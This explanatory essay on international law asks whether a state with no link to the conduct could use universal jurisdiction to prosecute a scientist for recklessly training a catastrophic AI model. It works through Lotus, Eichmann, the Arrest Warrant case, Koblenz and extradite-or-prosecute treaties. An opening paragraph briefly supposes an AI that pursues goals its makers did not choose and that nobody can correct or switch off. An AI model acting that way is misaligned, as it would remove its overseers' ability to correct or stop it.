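# Universal jurisdiction over the reckless development of catastrophic AI

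## What does universal jurisdiction allow a state to do?

Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to prosecute a crime solely because of the nature of the crime, without any link to the place where it happened, the suspect or the victims. Jalloh (2018), in *A Proposal for the International Law Commission to Study Universal Criminal Jurisdiction*, written for the UN's body of legal experts, warned that states share no single definition. His working definition, which most lawyers would recognise, comes from the Princeton University Program in Law and Public Affairs' *The Princeton Principles on Universal Jurisdiction* (2001). The idea developed between the 17th and 19th centuries in response to piracy on the high seas, and states later applied it to atrocities on land. According to *Universal Jurisdiction*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts,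 such cases ended in 27 convictions in 2024, and 16 countries brought 36 new prosecutions. In 2016 a court in Senegal convicted Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, who became the first former head of state to be found guilty under universal jurisdiction.

Whether a state could use the same power against people who recklessly build dangerous AI is a newer question, and no known statute, treaty or judgment allows it. Catastrophic AI here means AI whose development risks human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People lose control of a system when it pursues goals its makers did not choose and nobody can correct it or switch it off. The likelihood of such a catastrophe is disputed. Published estimates range from far below one percent to more than half, and there are no past cases to check them against.

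In a hypothetical case, a company registered in State A trains a model at a data centre in State B, despite internal documents that put the chance of losing control of the model at 10 percent. Some months later its chief scientist, a citizen of State A, goes on holiday to State C. The company has no office, staff or investors there and did none of the work there. Nothing has yet gone wrong with the model. Can State C put her on trial?

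### Making law and enforcing it

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes his definitions from the American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" summarise American law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, chiefly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply, which in criminal matters means arrest, search and seizure.

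In a criminal case, the power to adjudicate depends largely on the power to prescribe. O'Keefe (2004), in *Universal Jurisdiction*, points out that criminal courts, unlike civil ones, apply only the law of their own state, so a court may judge an act only if the legislature had the right to forbid it. Universal jurisdiction is a kind of jurisdiction to prescribe, so it concerns which acts a state may make criminal and gives its police no additional powers.

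O'Keefe uses two made-up countries, Hernia and Dyspepsia, to show that a state's right to make a law is separate from its right to enforce it. Hernia passes a law against whistling in Dyspepsia, then arrests a Dyspepsian tourist who had whistled at home. The arrest breaks no rule about enforcement, because it happened in Hernia, but Hernia had no right to regulate whistling in Dyspepsia. If Dyspepsian police instead cross into Hernia and seize one of their own citizens, whom they want for a murder in Dyspepsia, the arrest is unlawful even though the law against murder is valid.

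State C is in Hernia's position. The scientist is in its territory, so its police can arrest her without intruding on another state's territory. It still needs the right to criminalize what she did in State B.

States ordinarily get that right from a link between themselves and the conduct:

- Territory: the conduct took place in the state.
- Nationality: the person responsible is one of its citizens.
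- The victim's nationality ("passive personality"): a foreigner harmed one of its citizens abroad. Lawyers once fought over this basis and now largely accept it.
- Protection of vital state interests: a foreigner abroad threatened something fundamental to the state, such as its security or its currency.

Some states also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. The American Law Institute accepts this basis in a rule reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an online casebook, but O'Keefe regards it as still controversial, most of all in competition law. A state with none of these links must rely on universal jurisdiction. The Institute's rule on universal jurisdiction, set out in H2O's *Universality Principle*, applies "even if no specific connection exists" between the state and the conduct, but only to a short list of crimes. In the test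 case, State B has a link through territory and State A through nationality, while State C has no link.

A suspect's arrival in a state may, however, count as a link to that state. Many treaties oblige a state to try or extradite certain suspects it finds on its territory, and lawyers often call this universal jurisdiction. Three judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, thought the label careless. The *Joint Separate Opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal* (2002) described the duty as "an obligatory territorial jurisdiction over persons, albeit in relation to acts committed elsewhere".

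O'Keefe rejects that way of talking, and his argument seems stronger. The link has to exist when the person acts, because that is when the law has to bind her. Otherwise the state punishes her for something that its law did not forbid at the time. If she flies to State C months after a training run in State B, her arrival does not turn the training run into conduct on State C's territory. So State C would need a law that already applied to foreigners abroad when she did the work, unless international law itself already made her conduct a crime.

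### The *Lotus* and the limits of arrest

The leading authority on this question is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1927 the Permanent Court held that Turkey had not broken international law by prosecuting him.

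Discussion of the subject still starts from two passages of the judgment. In one, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom allows it. In the other, it gave states wide discretion to apply their law, within their own territory, to conduct abroad, except where a specific rule prohibits it.

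Universal jurisdiction allows any state to try a suspect whom it lawfully holds. It does not allow police from State C to enter State B without State B's consent to halt the training run, copy the model or question the engineers. (Force and countermeasures fall under separate rules.) O'Keefe adds that a state's courts may not subpoena witnesses or documents abroad either. That would seriously hamper a prosecutor in State C, because the document with the 10 percent figure is in another country. State C would have to ask State A or State B for it, unless the scientist had brought a copy.

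The rule applies even to the worst crimes. In May 1960, Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to their deaths, from Argentina. As Jalloh recounts, Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, which declared that such acts might endanger international peace if repeated and asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. Israel expressed regret, Argentina expelled its ambassador, and the two states eventually announced that the matter was closed. Israel kept Eichmann and tried him in 1961. The breach did not stop the prosecution in that case, but Israel still owed Argentina reparation.

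A lawyer for State C could cite the other *Lotus* passage but would be unwise to rest the whole case on it. The passage suggests that a state may legislate about anything abroad that no rule prohibits, and no rule mentions reckless AI development. But Turkey was connected to the case, since the Court could point to the effects of the collision on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. Higgins and colleagues called the passage "the high water mark of laissez-faire" and thought that later tendencies had significantly overtaken it, though they still saw some potential in it for international crimes. O'Keefe doubts that the theory makes much difference, because in practice other states tolerate such laws only when they fit one of the accepted bases of jurisdiction.

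Turkey prosecuted Demons for involuntary manslaughter, and nobody accused him of meaning any harm, so the lack of intent did not bar jurisdiction. This detail helps the argument for jurisdiction over reckless AI development, but eight people had died in his case and nobody has died in the test case.

### If the suspect stays away

If the scientist cancels her holiday, could State C still prosecute her? The International Court of Justice did not settle this when it had the chance in 2002. A Belgian magistrate had issued an international arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Neither Yerodia nor the alleged victims were Belgian, the events took place outside Belgium, and he was not in Belgium when the warrant was issued. The Court decided the case on a serving foreign minister's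 immunity, without ruling on whether Belgium had jurisdiction. Higgins and colleagues objected that it was academic to rule on immunity from a jurisdiction that might not exist.

The judges who did address jurisdiction disagreed. Higgins and colleagues concluded that the accused need not be present in the prosecuting state. In his separate opinion, Judge Rezek argued that a state may not use warrants or extradition requests to seek people in other countries who have no factual connection with it. O'Keefe is closer to Higgins and colleagues. He argues that issuing a warrant or trying an absent person involves no act on foreign soil, so general international law leaves both to each state's own rules. The principles drafted at the Princeton University Program in Law and Public Affairs take a middle position. They require the accused to be before the court for trial but allow a state to request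 extradition if it has already made out a prima facie case.

National practice varies just as much. Common-law courts generally require the accused to be present, while many civil-law countries allow trials in absentia (without the accused) on certain conditions. The Federal Judicial Center notes that many countries rule out such trials in universal jurisdiction cases. Argentina permits them if four months pass without anyone acting on an international warrant, or if another state ignores its request for extradition. A verdict in absentia would be of limited use to State C, since the scientist could avoid State C and any country likely to hand her over.

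Governments have debated such points in the UN General Assembly's legal committee since 2009. The United Nations' *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction* records that the Assembly asked a working group for its 2026 session to consider how the principle differs from "other related concepts".

Universal jurisdiction is most easily confused with the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals. The Federal Judicial Center loosely describes international tribunals as exercising universal jurisdiction through treaties, state consent or UN referrals. The Court can act when the conduct took place on a member's territory, when the suspect is a member's national, when a non-member accepts its jurisdiction, or when the Security Council refers a situation to it. Apart from the referral, these grounds rest on the ordinary links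 of territory and nationality, with states delegating their jurisdiction to the Court. In the test case, it would matter whether State A or State B had joined. State C's membership would give the Court no jurisdiction over the scientist, however long she stayed there. The Court can also try only the few crimes in its founding treaty.

### A threat to everyone

It is awkward to call State C unconnected, because a model that could kill everybody makes the people of State C potential victims. The effects would also reach State C's territory and destroy its security. Every state could claim the same connection, so it might seem that no state needs universal jurisdiction.

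The legal claim would be different, though. A state that relies on its own citizens, territory or security is defending itself and must show that the link is real. A state that relies on universal jurisdiction claims to act as one of the "agents for the international community", a phrase Higgins and colleagues attribute to its supporters, and must show that states generally accept that any state may punish the crime. O'Keefe's definition makes the two bases mutually exclusive, so State C's jurisdiction is not universal if its case against the scientist rests on a threat to its own fundamental interests.

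The self-defending claim also has problems. Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality is a poor fit while there is no victim. Jurisdiction based on effects, as stated in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987), covers conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" in the state, and a 10 percent risk of harm that nobody wants is neither an actual nor an intended effect. States do accept jurisdiction over some uncompleted foreign crimes, such as conspiracies to murder, but conspirators intend the result.

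The remaining basis for jurisdiction is the protection of vital interests, which is probably State C's best argument because it doesn't require death or physical damage. Its classic uses include counterfeiting and plots to assassinate a head of state. However, O'Keefe describes it as, at least in the past, less a general rule than a basis on which states tolerated jurisdiction over a few specific offences. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* also refers to conduct "directed against" the state's security, and the scientist's conduct was not directed against State C.

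The Institute's newer restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and Ryngaert cautions that some links are too thin to qualify. He questions, for instance, whether a dollar payment that clears through an American bank account gives the United States enough of a connection. A danger that every country shares equally gives State C no special connection. If it did, any government could try foreign officials who maintain nuclear weapons, which few governments would accept. State C could reply that the test allows new kinds of connection as state practice changes, as Ryngaert also notes, and that the possible death of its whole population is at least as serious as a forged banknote. That is a respectable argument, but it concerns State C's own interests, and winning it would not make reckless AI development a crime that every state may punish because of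 its nature alone.

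## Which crimes may every state already punish without a treaty?

To try the scientist based only on the nature of her conduct, State C would need support in customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Smith's *Coming to a Courtroom Near You* gives the standard definition: states follow a consistent and widespread practice and believe it has a basis in law, a belief called *opinio juris*. The UN's International Law Commission restated the test in 2018, requiring widespread, representative and consistent practice but no minimum number of years.

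The test is hard to apply to a power that states may choose not to use, since a government that never prosecutes foreign torturers may still believe it has the right to. Lawyers therefore look for statutes in which states claim the power, and for trials in which the prosecuting state had no link to the crime. They also look at how the defendant's own government reacted, since a government that had strong reason to protest but didn't probably accepted the claim. Trials held under a treaty are weaker evidence, because the prosecuting state may only be meeting its obligations to the other parties.

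### Piracy and genocide

Piracy is the clearest example of a crime that every state may already punish without a treaty. In October 2025, R. Mythili, a legal adviser at India's UN mission, told the General Assembly's legal committee that piracy on the high seas is the only crime over which universal jurisdiction is undisputed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea codified the old custom that any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and that its courts may decide the punishment.

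One reason Jalloh reports for the rule is that pirates act where no state has jurisdiction. This reason does not depend on piracy being uniquely wicked. In his 2002 declaration in the *Arrest Warrant* case, which concerned Belgium's warrant for Yerodia, Judge Ranjeva wrote that the seriousness of an offence is no basis for universal jurisdiction. If he is right, State C gains little by arguing that human extinction would be worse than piracy.

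A state with no connection to a genocide needs customary international law to prosecute it, because the 1948 Genocide Convention does not provide for universal jurisdiction. Article VI mentions only the courts of the state where the genocide took place and an international court whose jurisdiction the parties have accepted. An early draft included universal jurisdiction, but governments dropped it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice read Article VI as obliging states to prosecute genocide committed on their own territory while leaving them free to use any other basis of jurisdiction that international law allows. Jalloh nevertheless lists the Convention among the treaties that require states to prosecute crimes with which they may have no connection, and Mythili also named it as a treaty basis for universal jurisdiction.

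The trial of Eichmann in Jerusalem is a better starting point for the custom than Nuremberg, where some accounts begin. Smith and the Federal Judicial Center both describe the Allied trials of Nazi leaders as an exercise of universal jurisdiction, but the Nuremberg tribunal based its authority mainly on the sovereign power the Allies had taken over when Germany surrendered.

Israel charged Adolf Eichmann under a 1950 law for crimes committed in Europe before the state of Israel existed. His lawyer argued that Israel had no connection with the events and that the law was retroactive. In 1961 the District Court of Jerusalem held that the crimes offended against the law of nations itself, which had no criminal court at the time and so depended on national courts to enforce it. Like later judges, the court read Article VI of the Genocide Convention as imposing a duty on the state where the crime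 took place, without removing other states' jurisdiction. It found that the 1950 law was not unjust because it punished only what civilised nations already regarded as criminal. The court also relied on the bond between Israel and the Jewish people, a ground closer to self-protection. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in 1962. It agreed with both grounds but relied mainly on universality, and described Israel as an agent enforcing international law on behalf of everyone.

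Other governments let Eichmann's trial stand. Argentina's complaint was about the kidnapping. The Security Council resolution that asked for reparation also noted a worldwide concern that Eichmann should face justice, and West Germany never requested his extradition. The lack of objection to the trial itself is good evidence that other states accepted it. But the case is a weaker precedent for universal jurisdiction than its reputation suggests, because one of the court's two grounds for jurisdiction was a link to the victims. It also gives State C little help with retroactivity, since no nation regarded the scientist's conduct as criminal when she did it.

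### War crimes, crimes against humanity and torture

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require their parties to search for people suspected of "grave breaches", such as the wilful killing of prisoners of war, and to try them or hand them over. Nearly every state has joined, so the disagreement is about other war crimes, especially those committed in civil wars. In *UN General Assembly 80th session* (2025), a statement to the legal committee, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the Conventions, argues that state practice and *opinio juris* (acceptance of that practice as law) give states a right to universal jurisdiction over other serious violations, including those in civil wars.

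The United States government disputed an earlier version of this claim in 2006, objecting that few of the statutes and cases the ICRC had collected involved a state with no link to the crime. That criticism was fair then, but it has lost some force as European courts have tried more people for crimes in foreign civil wars.

Crimes against humanity have no treaty of their own. *Εγκλήματα κατά της ανθρωπότητας* ("Crimes against humanity", 2026), an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that Maria Michael, Cyprus's ambassador to the UN, called this a significant gap. A conference to write a treaty opens in 2028. Until there is a treaty, a state that prosecutes a foreigner for crimes against humanity abroad relies more on customary international law than it would for war crimes or torture. States bring such prosecutions fairly often.

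Torture lies somewhere in between. Most torture trials rely on the 1984 Convention against Torture for jurisdiction, so they provide little evidence of custom. In 2025 an American jury convicted Michael Correa, a Gambian who had belonged to a paramilitary unit, of torture committed in The Gambia in 2006, and a judge sentenced him to 67 and a half years in prison. Smith notes that he was the first foreigner convicted under the American torture statute whose only connection with the United States was his presence there. The Gambia had not ratified the Convention in 2006, so the case is somewhat better evidence of custom than most, though a single conviction is still limited evidence.

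### The dissent in the *Arrest Warrant* case

The judges of the International Court of Justice disagreed sharply about these questions in 2002. The Court held that a serving foreign minister has full immunity from foreign criminal courts, even for war crimes, and that Belgium had breached this immunity simply by issuing the warrant and circulating it abroad. By ten votes to six, it ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant. A minister can still face trial at home, before some international courts, or abroad if his own state waives the immunity. After leaving office, he can also be tried abroad for private acts or for acts before or after his time as minister. *The Judgement of the International Court of Justice in the Arrest Warrant Case* (2003) criticised the Court for giving thin reasons for the customary rule of immunity, so the problem of proof is not limited to universal jurisdiction.

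The Court did not rule on jurisdiction because, as an African Union report recounts, the two governments no longer contested it. Several judges addressed it anyway. In *Separate Opinion of President Guillaume*, Guillaume (2002) recognised piracy as the only true case of universal jurisdiction under customary law. In his view, treaties had added a further kind, but only over suspects present in the prosecuting state. He thought giving every court power over such crimes would bring judicial chaos and mostly benefit powerful states.

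Higgins and colleagues started from similar facts but did not infer a prohibition. They reviewed legislation and case law in seven countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States, and found no clear instance of a state asserting jurisdiction with no link at all, not even the suspect's presence. They also refused to treat the extradite-or-prosecute treaties as proof of an established custom. But states need not legislate up to the limit of what international law allows, so a shortage of broad statutes may show only caution. The three judges would accept universal jurisdiction over the most heinous crimes provided, for instance, that the prosecutor is independent of the government and the prosecuting state first offers the case to the suspect's own state. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Van den Wyngaert* went further and held that international law permits universal jurisdiction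 over war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Guillaume's position is easier to defend if custom must rest on completed trials, because there had been few by 2002. It has weakened since, as trials have accumulated without causing chaos. The African Union report, which relies heavily on these opinions, lists only piracy, war crimes under the Geneva Conventions and "potentially" genocide.

### The Koblenz trial

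Anwar Raslan, a Syrian, ran interrogations at a detention centre in Damascus as an officer in Syria's General Intelligence Service. He later obtained asylum in Germany, where police arrested him in 2019. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced him to life in prison for crimes against humanity committed in Syria against Syrians. According to Smith, he was responsible for the torture of more than 4,000 people, 27 killings and sexual violence.

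The prosecution needed a German law that already defined the crime and covered Raslan when he acted in 2011 and 2012. Germany's code of international crimes had been in force since 2002, and it applies to crimes against humanity abroad even when they have no connection with Germany. Its definition of these crimes follows the one in the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court and requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The Koblenz judges found that the Syrian government's violent repression of protest was such an attack and that Raslan had knowingly taken part in it.

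German prosecutors may drop such a case if the suspect is not in Germany and is unlikely to come. Raslan lived in Germany, as did many survivors who could testify. No better court was available, because Syria was not going to try him and had not joined the International Criminal Court, and Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council referral to the court in 2014.

Under O'Keefe's argument about timing, Germany's jurisdiction over Raslan was still universal even though he was later present in Germany. But because he was there, the trial does not contradict the finding of Higgins and colleagues, who were looking for cases in which the suspect was not present. Like Germany, State C could have the suspect in custody, and perhaps no other court would be willing to try the case, but it has no statute, no agreed definition of the crime and no survivors to call as witnesses.

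### Slavery, aggression and the length of the list

Lawyers often include slavery among the crimes that every state may punish without a treaty, though little state practice supports this. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a warship may stop and board a foreign vessel suspected of carrying slaves, but the duty to punish falls on the state whose flag the vessel flies. In piracy cases, by contrast, the state that makes the seizure may also hold the trial. Enslavement can be a crime against humanity when it is part of a large attack on civilians, and a prosecutor would probably choose that charge.

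Aggression, the crime of planning or waging an unlawful war, is more doubtful. The Federal Judicial Center notes that some countries give their courts universal jurisdiction over it. But the International Law Commission's 1996 draft code allowed all states to try genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, while reserving aggression for an international court, except that a state could try its own nationals. A verdict on aggression requires one country's judges to rule that another country's government broke the law, and few governments will submit to that. Even Germany's code, which is broad on other crimes, covers aggression only if the suspect is German or the attack is on Germany.

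Three attempts to list these crimes show where there is agreement. Scholars drafted a set of principles at Princeton in 2001. The African Union produced a model law in 2012, described by Jalloh, as a template for national legislation. The American Law Institute included its list in section 413 of the Fourth Restatement, published in 2018.

| Crime | Princeton principles (2001) | African Union model law (2012) | Restatement (Fourth), section 413 (2018) |
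|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War crimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genocide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crimes against humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Torture | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Slavery | Yes | Not listed separately | Slave trade |
| Aggression | Yes, as "crimes against peace" | No | No |
| Terrorism | No | Yes | Certain acts |
| Drug trafficking | No | Yes | No |

Four crimes appear on all the lists, but the lists change over time. The Institute's 1987 restatement included aircraft hijacking and omitted torture and crimes against humanity. Section 413 introduces its crimes with the words "such as", so the Institute did not regard the list as closed. State C could cite that wording, but it shows only that custom can add crimes. A state that wants to add one must still prove that custom has done so, and the restatement does not count as government practice because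 private American lawyers wrote it.

### Counting laws and trials

The 2012 update of Amnesty International's survey of national laws found that 147 of the 193 UN members had given their courts universal jurisdiction over at least one of war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture. The Federal Judicial Center also puts the share above 75 percent. However, a country counts even if its law covers only one of these crimes, and many of the laws implement treaties or apply only to suspects who are in the country. The survey is therefore strong evidence that states accept universal jurisdiction in general, but much weaker evidence that they accept it for any particular crime.

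Trials under universal jurisdiction are rare. Langer and Eason (2019), in *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction*, counted trials between 1961 and 2017. Smith cites percentages from their study that imply a total of 61, or roughly one a year. Africans were 45.9 percent of defendants overall and 52.9 percent in the last decade of the period. Langer and Eason found that trials were becoming more frequent, which strengthens the case for a basis in customary international law. The large share of African defendants also explains why African governments complain of selective use.

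The latest annual count, the *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) from the Swiss organisation TRIAL International, covers 86 cases in 20 countries, with 34 new cases and 23 convictions during 2025. The previous edition had 95 cases in 16 countries, according to *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025), published by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups. New cases and convictions were also slightly below their 2024 totals, although the 2026 page describes figures "increasing year by year". An April 2026 page from FIDH gives 91 cases instead of 86. The review also includes cases that rest on the nationality of the suspect or the victim, and it leaves out confidential investigations. None of these totals is an exact count of trials by unconnected states, but they do support the conclusion that several European countries now run such trials routinely and that countries elsewhere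 occasionally do.

Some states have also narrowed their universal jurisdiction laws. The Federal Judicial Center records that Belgium did so after complaints against senior American officials over the 1991 Gulf War, and that Spain did so after its courts issued arrest warrants over Tibet for two former Chinese presidents. Both changes followed pressure from a powerful government. They are better evidence of whom states dare to prosecute than of whether the law allows prosecution, but a sceptic can fairly count them as state practice too.

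### Deadlock at the United Nations

The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, began debating universal jurisdiction in 2009 at the request of Tanzania, acting for the African states. The African Union had objected to European indictments of senior Rwandan officials. As Jalloh recounts, the African Union affirmed the principle of universal jurisdiction but wanted a moratorium on warrants and an international body to hear complaints about abuse. By January 2018 it was lamenting an "apparent impasse" in the General Assembly.

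The positions have barely moved. In 2023 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, warned the committee against unwarranted expansion of the list of crimes. The *EU Statement* (2025) defended universal jurisdiction as an exceptional tool for "core international crimes" when states with closer links, or international courts, cannot or will not act. India wants it used only as a last resort and insists that it is distinct from treaty duties to extradite or prosecute. Before the 2026 session, the UN had posted observations from five governments: Argentina, Guatemala, Malaysia, Qatar and Tunisia. The committee returned to the subject that October, when the ICRC delivered its *Statement on universal jurisdiction to the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee* (2026).

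In 2017, several Latin American and Caribbean governments favoured referring the question to the International Law Commission or were open to it, but the Non-Aligned Movement called this premature (United Nations, *Summary record of the 13th meeting*, 2017). Jalloh, then a member of the Commission, proposed a study that would define universal jurisdiction and possibly draw up a non-exhaustive list of crimes. In 2018 the Commission put the topic on its long-term programme, which is in effect a waiting list, but by 2025 it had not begun work.

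The deadlock weakens State C's case. Governments that cannot agree on the status of crimes against humanity after decades of trials are unlikely to reach a shared conviction about AI training runs. So many states oppose a longer list of crimes that a new one could hardly have widespread and representative support without some of them.

### What the listed crimes have in common

Besides the pirate's lawless location, Jalloh gives two reasons for universal jurisdiction: some crimes violate values all legal systems share, and some are so large that they threaten the peace and security of every state. A catastrophe caused by AI would fit both descriptions. These reasons explain why states might want to extend universal jurisdiction, but states accepted it for the core crimes on the list only after much else was in place.

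Each of those crimes has a definition that most governments accept, usually because they negotiated it in a treaty. Lawyers disagree about borderline cases, such as which attacks count as "systematic", but a German judge and a Senegalese judge would apply much the same test. Governments have no comparable definition that specifies how much risk makes training a model criminal, or who should measure that risk.

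Practice then developed slowly, with more than sixty years between the Eichmann judgment and the latest convictions. Specialists still disagree about what the trials prove. Under the Commission's test, a custom could form faster if states acted together and explained why. For reckless AI development, there are no statutes or trials of this kind to build on.

The trials that developed universal jurisdiction, such as those of Adolf Eichmann and Anwar Raslan, dealt with harm that had already happened. International law also punishes some unfinished crimes, including attempted genocide and incitement to genocide, but the offender must intend the result, and a reckless AI developer does not intend a catastrophe.

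## How have treaties widened the list?

Where customary law does not provide universal jurisdiction over a crime, governments can create it by treaty. These treaties usually impose a duty to extradite or prosecute, under which a party that finds a suspect must submit the case to its own prosecutors or send the suspect to a state with a link to the crime. Jalloh, counting generously, lists more than twenty such treaties, on subjects as varied as counterfeiting, drug trafficking, recruiting mercenaries, torture and hostage-taking. A government that wanted to add reckless AI development would therefore need to persuade other governments to sign a treaty, but would not need to show that the conduct is as wicked as genocide.

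### How the duty works

The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005) contains a modern version of the duty, and the planned convention on crimes against humanity follows the same model. It has four steps:

1. Article 2 defines the offences, which include making a radioactive device with intent to kill.
2. Article 5 requires every party to make those offences crimes under its own law, with penalties that reflect their gravity.
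3. Article 9 requires every party to give its courts jurisdiction over offences on its territory or by its nationals. Its courts must also have jurisdiction over a suspect who is merely present, if the state does not extradite the suspect to a party with a listed link.
4. Article 11 requires a party that finds a suspect and does not extradite to submit the case to its prosecutors.

Suppose an AI treaty copied these articles, and States A, B and C had all joined before the training run. When the scientist landed in State C, it would have to investigate, detain her if the facts justified it, and notify States A and B. It would then have to hand her over or send the file to its prosecutors, who would treat it like any other grave case and could drop it if the evidence was weak. The treaty would also resolve O'Keefe's objection about timing, because State C's law would already have covered foreigners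 abroad when she did the work.

State C would also find it easier to get evidence, such as the document with the 10 percent figure. Article 14 obliges parties to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance", including by supplying evidence. However, Article 7 lets a party withhold information if its own law forbids disclosure or if disclosure would jeopardise its security. A government that regarded its leading AI company as a strategic asset would probably use that exception.

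### Comparing five treaties

The Geneva Conventions impose the most demanding duty. Each party must search for people suspected of grave breaches and try them, "regardless of their nationality". It may instead hand a suspect over to another party only if that party has made out a prima facie case.

The 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking set the pattern for later treaties. It requires a party that finds a hijacker and does not extradite him to submit the case for prosecution "without exception whatsoever and whether or not the offence was committed in its territory". The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings and the 2005 nuclear terrorism convention repeat those words almost exactly. The 1984 Convention against Torture leaves them out but imposes essentially the same duty.

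| Treaty | Conduct it covers | What a party must do with a suspect it finds | Military exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Grave breaches, such as wilfully killing prisoners of war | Try the suspect or hand the suspect to another party | None |
| Hague hijacking convention (1970) | Seizing an aircraft in flight by force or threat | Extradite or submit for prosecution | Military, customs and police aircraft |
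| Convention against Torture (1984) | Intentionally inflicting severe pain, with an official's involvement | Extradite or submit for prosecution | None |
| Terrorist bombings convention (1997) | Using a lethal device in a public place, intending death or extensive destruction | Extradite or submit for prosecution | Most activities of armed forces |
| Nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Making, possessing or using radioactive devices, intending serious harm | Extradite or submit for prosecution | Most activities of armed forces |

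Each of the five treaties deals with deliberate conduct, and in most of them the offender means to hurt or coerce someone. A government could apply the same jurisdictional rules to recklessness, but the treaties offer no model for defining a reckless offence.

### *Belgium v Senegal*

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then took refuge in Senegal. When victims filed a complaint there in 2000, the Senegalese courts found they had no jurisdiction, because Senegal had never passed the law that the Convention against Torture required. Belgium, which had citizens among the complainants, asked for his extradition in 2005, and a court in Dakar held it could not act against a former head of state. Senegal referred the matter to the African Union, changed its criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008, and then said it could not afford the trial. Belgium sued Senegal in 2009.

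In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the International Court of Justice found that Senegal should have opened an inquiry into Habré by 2000 at the latest. It held that neither lack of money, nor Senegal's own law, nor the referral to the African Union excused the delay. The Court unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. It explained that the Convention obliges a state to prosecute and gives it the option of extraditing instead, so the state must act even if no other state has requested extradition.

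The Court held that Belgium did not have to prove any injury of its own, because each party owes these duties to all the other parties, which share an interest in denying torturers a refuge. Such a duty is an obligation *erga omnes partes*. It is narrower than an obligation *erga omnes*, which a state owes to every other state. If an AI treaty created a similar duty, any party could sue a government that sheltered the scientist, even though her model had harmed nobody.

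That remedy depends on the parties' consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Belgium could sue because the Convention against Torture refers unresolved disputes to the Court and Senegal had accepted that clause. The nuclear terrorism convention has a similar clause, but parties may opt out when they join, and the United Nations records that China and India both did. An AI treaty with the same option might leave the most important parties outside the Court's jurisdiction.

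The Court also held that the duty covered only torture allegedly committed after 26 June 1987, when the Convention came into force for Senegal, although Senegal was free to prosecute earlier acts. A treaty signed after the scientist's training run would thus not oblige State C to act on that run. Prosecuting her anyway would raise a more serious retroactivity problem than Habré's case did, because states had long treated torture as a crime. Even so, a West African regional court ruled in 2010 that Senegal had to respect non-retroactivity and could try Habré only through a special international procedure. Senegal eventually did so with the African Union, and he was convicted in 2016, sixteen years after the first complaint.

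The judgment did not settle whether states have any such duty without a treaty. Belgium had argued that custom also required Senegal to prosecute crimes against humanity, but the Court found that the two governments had no dispute on that point when Belgium filed its claim. Judge Abraham thought the Court should have decided the question and rejected Belgium's argument.

### *United States v Yunis*

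In June 1985 Fawaz Yunis and four other armed men seized a Royal Jordanian airliner in Beirut and demanded that Palestinians leave Lebanon. After failing to land in Tunis, they returned to Beirut, released the passengers and blew up the plane. Two of the passengers were American. According to *United States of America v. Fawaz Yunis*, a case record from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC), undercover FBI agents lured Yunis onto a yacht in September 1987 by promising a drug deal. They arrested him once the yacht entered international waters, avoiding the kind of arrest on another state's territory that had caused the dispute over Eichmann. A jury in Washington convicted him of conspiracy, hostage-taking and air piracy, and he received concurrent sentences of five, thirty and twenty years.

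The two main charges relied on different links to the United States. The hostage statute, which carried out a 1979 treaty, applied because two hostages were American, so the appeal court did not need to rely on Yunis's presence. The hijacking statute, which carried out the Hague convention, required the offender to be "found" in the United States. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1419* notes that the courts accepted this although agents had brought Yunis there by force. It adds that the law still covers the hijacking of a foreign aircraft with no American aboard if the hijacker later turns up in the United States, which is the position State C would want for AI.

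The courts also discussed universal jurisdiction under customary international law. In *United States v. Yunis* (1988), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described it as belonging to "any forum that obtains physical custody" of someone who has committed certain heinous offences. O'Keefe rejects this reasoning, which treats custody as the source of the power. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1103* reports that the appeal court also found the prosecution consistent with the customary principle of universality. But two Americans were among the hostages, so the court never had to decide a case with no link to the United States. Another American appeal court later read the list of crimes that custom covers more narrowly in *United States v. Yousef*.

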